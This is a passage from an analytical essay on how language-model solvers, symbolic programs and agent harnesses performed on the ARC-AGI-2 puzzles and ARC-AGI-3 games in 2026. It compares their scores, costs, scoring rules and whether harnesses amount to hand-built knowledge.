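Trelis and Frieder tried much the same idea a year apart and scored 1.67% and 87.22%, respectively. The models that write the programs changed in that time, but the interpreter did not. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the same family as Frieder's, scored 42.4% on the semi-private set by itself. It cost 45 cents a puzzle, slightly more than the contest allows, and scored 22.8% on its lowest reasoning setting.

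Stockfish's hand-written evaluation became redundant as networks improved. On puzzles, by contrast, better language models made program-writing work where it had failed. People used to supply the knowledge of which operations a puzzle might need, and now the model does. People still supply the programming language, the loop and the order of the steps, none of which is specific to mirrors or shapes.

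### What the written programs contribute

It is harder to say how much of the score comes from running code and how much from the model's reasoning. Frieder concludes that his result came from many complementary choices, not any single component. That is a sensible conclusion about engineering, but it doesn't quantify the programs' contribution.

The best evidence comes from Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026). The company let commercial models run Python as they worked and compared them with the same models reasoning in text. On the public ARC-AGI-2 set, running Python raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached 85.28%. The agent is only 350 lines of Python.

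This resembles an ablation, but Symbolica sells the framework it tested and used publicly available puzzles. An agent that can run code may also spend longer on each puzzle, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

Even if the gains are real, they can't all carry over to newer models, because Opus 5 already scored above 90% on the semi-private set. The benefit should last longer in a contest whose limits force entrants to use weaker models, just as small models gained most from a grammar mask.

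*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) runs the opposite test, removing the language model and keeping the search. In the full system, the model writes starting programs for up to 60% of the 12 hours, and a genetic algorithm then tries to improve them by repeatedly altering and recombining programs and keeping the best. When the algorithm started from random programs instead, it found no program that reproduced all the examples of any puzzle. This is a weak control because the test setup changed during development, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of program length.

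### A solver with no network

AlexNot, a program by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, shows how far the purely symbolic approach can go in 2026. It searches for programs by evolution, much like the genetic algorithm above, but hand-written pattern-matchers supply the starting point instead of a language model. They detect the sort of grid features that people notice at once and steer the search towards programs that use them.

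AlexNot also favors short programs, on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that compresses it most. Choosing one of the 50 operations from earlier takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so a two-step program takes 11.3 bits to write down and a four-step program 22.6. If each extra bit halves a program's plausibility, the two-step program is 2,500 times as plausible as the four-step one when both fit the examples. In the mirror puzzle, this leads to the right program, because reversing a row is simpler than swapping its two ends.

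AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public ARC-AGI-2 set, or 13.33%. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three private scores of 2025, though the winner had 24.03%. It is far above Icecuber's 1.6%, on puzzles chosen to resist brute force. AlexNot's developers could see the public puzzles, which may have raised its score.

AlexNot used 30 seconds of one processor's time per puzzle, at a cost of about $0.000035. NVARC cost 20 cents per puzzle, about 5,700 times as much. On the contest's hardware, AlexNot finished all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes of the 12 hours allowed. Case and Danger used the remaining time to run NVARC as well, and the combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard.

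If NVARC alone would have scored about 24% there, the symbolic solver added 7.5 points, a little over half of what it solves by itself. The solver therefore solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, much as Wu's method solved two geometry problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. The comparison is rough because NVARC's 24.03% comes from the private set. Still, a gain of this size for almost no computation is a good argument for the hybrid, at least with 2025 networks.

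A symbolic partner can add less to a stronger network. The best entries of 2026 scored three times as high as the combination, and a score of 91.25% leaves only about ten puzzles for a partner to solve. Those are presumably among the hardest, and AlexNot is unlikely to solve many of them. Small networks have improved too. Faisal mentions a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard without a symbolic partner.

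Cost is the one measure on which AlexNot clearly wins, and its main competitors there are cheap neural networks. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch at test time in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. That is about $0.0017 for each of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, some 48 times AlexNot's cost. Vakde's network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score, so for now the symbolic program beats the cheapest networks on the harder puzzles as well as on cost.

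Case and Danger present AlexNot as proof that symbolic reasoning can be cheap and that people can read every step of it. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and Claude helped them write AlexNot's code. They would like language models to turn more of their own skills into such programs, so that the main expense would be writing each program once, and running it would cost almost nothing.

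## Games with unstated rules: hand-built harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with solved examples, so a solver can check any rule it thinks of. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, has no examples and no instructions. It puts an agent into a small game, and the agent has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People usually manage this within minutes, but the best language models available in March scored below 1%.

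By November the top score was 100%. Much of the early progress came from harnesses, software that manages a model's memory, tools, checks and repeated attempts. Some harnesses make the model write the game's rules as a program, which is close to what Marcus has long asked for. Others only help the model remember what it has done.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. A trick that a developer writes for one game should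 therefore be of little use in another.

Ten members of the public try each game without practice. The baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median person among those who finished it, which means the third best of four or five. An agent that finishes the level in *a* actions, against a baseline of *h*, scores

(*h* / *a*)²

Suppose the human baseline is 12 actions and the agent needs 16. It scores (12 / 16)², or 56%. With 24 actions it would score 25%, and with 60 actions 4%. ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the human baseline, so 4% is about the lowest score for a finished level.

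ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives each level a weight equal to its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, an agent that scores 100% on levels 1 and 2, 56.25% on level 3 and 25% on level 4, and never finishes the last two, scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.5625 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 27%, for the game. Perfect play on the first four levels would have earned only 10 / 21, or 48%.

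An agent that beats the baseline on a level can score slightly over 100% on it, but not enough to make up for levels it never finished. The baseline was originally the second-best person's action count, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early guess could then dominate a player's score. ARC Prize loosened the baseline and the cap on level scores in April. The scoring is still demanding, and OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would get 48%.

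Only moves in the game count against an agent's score, so the agent can think for an hour, run a thousand lines of code or simulate a million moves without penalty. The scoring therefore rewards any method that replaces moves with computation, including search.

ARC Prize made 25 games public and kept 110 hidden, in a semi-private and a private set of 55 each. The public games are easier, and developers can study them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human games, to show how little a public score can mean.

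### Schema: a game's rules as a program

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema that makes a language model work like a physicist. In an invented game that illustrates the steps, the screen contains a red block, some grey cells, a few yellow cells and a green outline.

1. The model decides what the objects are. It has pressed "right" and seen the red cells shift together, so it records them as one block with a position. The block never enters a grey cell, so it records the grey cells as walls.
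2. It writes the rules as a program that takes the current state and a key and returns the next state.

```
def step(state, key):
    x, y = state["block"]
    dx, dy = MOVES[key]
    if (x + dx, y + dy) not in state["walls"]:
        x, y = x + dx, y + dy
    return {**state, "block": (x, y)}
```

3. It runs the program on every move played so far. The program predicts the first five correctly. On the sixth, the block entered a yellow cell and came to rest one cell beyond it, and the program predicted that it would stop on the yellow cell.
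4. It revises the program. Two more lines, which push the block one cell further whenever it lands on yellow, make all six predictions correct.
5. It guesses that the goal is to reach the green outline, and searches inside the program for a way there. Ten presses of four keys can be combined in 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways. But the block can only be in one of 4,096 cells, so a search that remembers where it has been needs to examine at most 4,096 positions.
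6. It plays the plan in the real game. If a frame differs from the prediction, the model has learned something and goes back to the earlier steps.

Step 3 is the same check that program-writing systems use on grid puzzles, and it has the same weakness. The log has no case of a wall right behind a yellow cell, and there the revised program would put the block inside the wall. An agent in a game can recover from such a mistake because the failed move is added to the log, but a puzzle solver with two attempts gets no such information.

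The people who built Schema wrote the order of these steps. The model wrote the objects, the rules and the guess about the goal.

Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the same games under ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives the model a few sentences of instructions and no tools.

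Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize has not verified them. Their procedure also inflates the scores somewhat. They ran each game once and, if it scored below 80, ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Suppose a system gets either 60 or 100 on a game, with equal chance. A single run averages 80, while rerunning after every 60 and keeping the better score averages 90, even if the second run is no stronger. The rule also requires seeing the score, which an agent meeting a new game can't do. These effects might account for several points, but not for a gap of 82.

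### A harness that only remembers

The 13.33% score also has a problem. OpenAI staff were surprised that a model that had solved open math problems did so badly at simple games, so they examined its attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two causes for the poor performance.

The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the thinking behind them, so it worked out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about 42 screens. One of the most efficient agents on the public games averages 36 actions per level, so the model may have had room for little more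 than one level. The later levels, which count the most, depend on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it grows too long. Neither setting involves objects, rules or programs. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

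So part of Schema's apparent gain came from removing a handicap. Measured from 38.3%, Schema's lead with the same model falls from 82 points to 57. Those 57 points still combine the effects of several things, including the program, the test against past moves, the repeated runs and whatever other memory the harness provides.

François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them, so long as companies report the settings and the cost. OpenAI scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden games on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, though The Decoder reports that OpenAI's score beat Anthropic's.

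### Perfect scores without a required program

Several harnesses without a program do just as well as Schema, which suggests that the program isn't its important part. *VISTA* (He, 2026) gives a model images of the game and a visual memory that keeps every past screen unaltered, which the model can search and rearrange as it reasons. With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 went from 40.68% to 100% on the 25 public games and used 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. VISTA also did far better than minimal harnesses with the same model on three other sets of visual games and puzzles, which is good evidence that its design isn't fitted to ARC-AGI-3.

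NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% with the same model and AVO, a coding agent its engineers first built to speed up low-level programs for graphics processors. AVO has a memory that persists across conversations and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. Its developers chose not to add a layer for modelling game rules because they wanted to test a general agent. NVIDIA gives the agent the screen as text, whereas He uses images. AVO finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, compared with 7,542 for VISTA.

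NVIDIA's headline claim is that the system raised Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% is ARC Prize's score of 30.2% on the hidden games, while the 100% is on the public games. He's 40.68% is a better baseline, which makes the gain about 59 points instead of 70. NVIDIA warns against treating the comparison as a measure of AVO's contribution, since the reasoning settings also differed.

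| Harness | Model | Harness requires a program of the rules | Score on the public games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 13.3% |
| Standard, with reasoning kept and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 38.3% |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 95.35% |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Yes | 98.98% |
| VISTA's baseline | Claude Opus 5 | No | 40.68% |
| VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | No | 100% |
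| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | No | 100% |
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | No | 99.95% |

A harness built around programs raised one model's score by 57 points from about 38%, and a harness built around visual memory raised another model's score by 59 points from about 41%. Because the models differ, these results can't rank the two designs, but they give no sign that requiring a program is essential.

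Strands Agents, in the last row, is a general kit for building agents. It did not set out a scheme for modelling games, yet its agent wrote 734 scripts for itself over the 25 games, about 29 a game. Programs can be useful even when nobody requires them. The developers also say that Strands Agents used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores, because it kept the history in an outside log and fetched only the relevant parts.

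Requiring a system to write a program doesn't guarantee a good score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported results on the public games. DreamTeam, in which six agents build and revise an executable model, scored 38.1% in May for $18,000. In July, baseline1, a coding agent that writes a Python model of the game, tests it and plans inside it, scored 99.0% for $400. Polyphony Agent also writes each game's rules as Python files, but it scored 19.8% that month. The leaderboard doesn't show which language models these systems used, and differences between those models may explain much of the spread.

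### The hidden games

ARC Prize wanted its official ranking to measure models, not the people who build software around them, so it gave every model the same short instruction and no harness made for the games. It had previously hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on all 25. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness.

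Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly all the same.

| Tested or reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | not reported |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | not reported |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
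| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The spring score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported the 100% score in November.

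The provider adapter is ARC Prize's response to OpenAI's complaint. Like OpenAI's two settings, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, whereas the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapter contains no knowledge about games and no program that encodes their rules.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model wrote down each unfamiliar game as a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In one game it noted the level, the direction a hub was pointing, the length of each mechanism and what each control did. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

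In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that OpenAI has said little about how the system works.

He has a point, since his critics doubted for years that such models were worth having. But the evidence supports using symbols, not adding a symbolic component. Schema runs the model's rules in an interpreter, which follows them exactly. Under the standard harness, Astra had no interpreter. It wrote rules as text and its network reasoned from them, so it could misapply a rule it had stated correctly. ARC Prize acknowledges that a provider may run its own tools behind its interface, where outsiders can't see them. If OpenAI does this, Astra may be a hybrid.

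Training on similar tasks may explain part of the rise, as it may have on the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning on one of those puzzles used the right colour for each digit, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours. A company could also generate thousands of small games with unstated rules and train on them, but the benefit would be limited because the hidden games are deliberately unlike the public ones.

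### Whether the gain shrinks

In chess, the hand-written evaluation lost its value as learned ones improved. To see whether the same is true of harnesses, we have to compare scores on the same games, and the hidden games give the cleanest comparison. At the highest reasoning setting, the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 36 points. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points, and Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest standard score of the three, gained 48.

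Stronger models gain less from the adapter, but this is inevitable because all three models score close to 100% with it. Each model's gain is therefore roughly the difference between 100% and its score without the adapter. Finding out whether memory helps the strongest models less would require a harder test. ARC Prize plans one, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings are more informative, since only the amount of thinking changes.

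| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More thinking added 24 points without the adapter and nothing with it. Because the model can re-derive what it has forgotten, more thinking can make up for some of the missing memory, but here it closed less than half of the gap. It is also an expensive substitute, since the run with the adapter cost 60% less at medium effort.

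Results on the public games go back further, and there the gain from a harness seems to have grown at first. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2%. Later in the year, a general agent kit running Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%. The comparison is loose because the programs differ, but they offer much the same tools, and the obvious difference is the model. A code interpreter doesn't help a model that can't work out the rules, which would also explain why Opus 4.6 scored zero on one of ARC Prize's test games with or without a harness.

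If this is right, the value of a harness rises and then falls as models improve. It is small while the model is too weak to use the tools, large once the model can use them but can't manage without them, and small again when the model scores nearly as well alone. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with only its own notes, so the value of a harness may already be falling for it.

### The offline contest

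ARC-AGI-3 also has an offline Kaggle contest, with a private set of games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. That score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's under the standard harness, but the two systems played different games, and Tufa Labs chose its own harness.

An earlier version of Tufa Labs' agent, called The Duck, won one of the contest's interim prizes. ARC Prize says it was the only winning entry that let the model write code, while the others had the model pick one action at a time. The Duck ran Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and chose for itself how to represent each game. The team kept the harness light and found that hand-crafted tools made the results worse. It attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images.

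The Duck also dropped its oldest messages to make room for new ones, as the standard harness had done with GPT-5.6 Sol. This may have done less harm because the Duck could write what it had learned into code.

Frieder, whose ARC-AGI-2 entry also had agents write and test programs, entered this contest and scored 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. His agents test a guess with a short batch of moves, then record the result in files that hold confirmed rules, rejected guesses, and reusable scripts. The files remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one starts. He did not train any weights on the test games and had no learned method for exploring, but one of his two final submissions switched, after six of its nine hours, to weights improved earlier by reinforcement learning.

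The list of ruled-out guesses may be the cleverest item, because an agent that remembers only what worked will eventually repeat its failures and waste moves. But Frieder did not measure how much the files helped by themselves.

Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's paper prize with a similar approach. They gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

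### Is a harness hand-built knowledge?

The case against harnesses extends Sutton's argument. People no longer write chess features or geometry rules, but they write instructions, fixed roles and sequences of steps for a language model, which help today's model and may hold back the next one. ARC Prize makes a similar argument in its paper, where it refuses to rank harnesses because it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for one benchmark. Its experiment with three games supports that decision, as does Tufa Labs' discovery that its own tools got in the way.

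The paper also predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside researchers into the companies' own software and then into their models. It cites step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1. The provider adapter looks like another example, since in only a few months memory across moves went from a feature of home-made harnesses to a setting on the official ranking.

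NVIDIA takes the opposite view, writing, "What transfers is not domain knowledge, but the machinery for sustained autonomous progress." The parts that keep a record, test guesses against it and run code contain no knowledge of any particular game. AVO had used the same machinery to speed up software. These parts also pass the test that a reader suggested to Brooks, because a complete record of past moves never rules out a correct theory of the game. They let an agent use extra computation to play better, as Sutton thinks a method should.

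Both sides can be right, because "harness" covers several different things. A log of past screens and an interpreter are general. An instruction to look for keys and doors would build in knowledge of games, and it would fail wherever there were no keys or doors. Schema lies in between. It makes the model begin by dividing the screen into objects, and objects are on Sutton's list of things that researchers should stop building in. This works on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the designers built every game from objects that persist, move and collide. It is unclear whether it would work on a problem that doesn't divide so neatly into objects, such as a price series or a patient's symptoms.

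Features can be "absorbed" into the network or into the software around it. Training put step-by-step reasoning into the network's weights, while stored reasoning and compaction went into the provider's software, where a program still controls what to keep and when to summarise. OpenAI trains its models with these features switched on, so the models and features have adapted to each other, but the storage is still outside the network. Users see a single model and a score of 100%, although the harness is still running.
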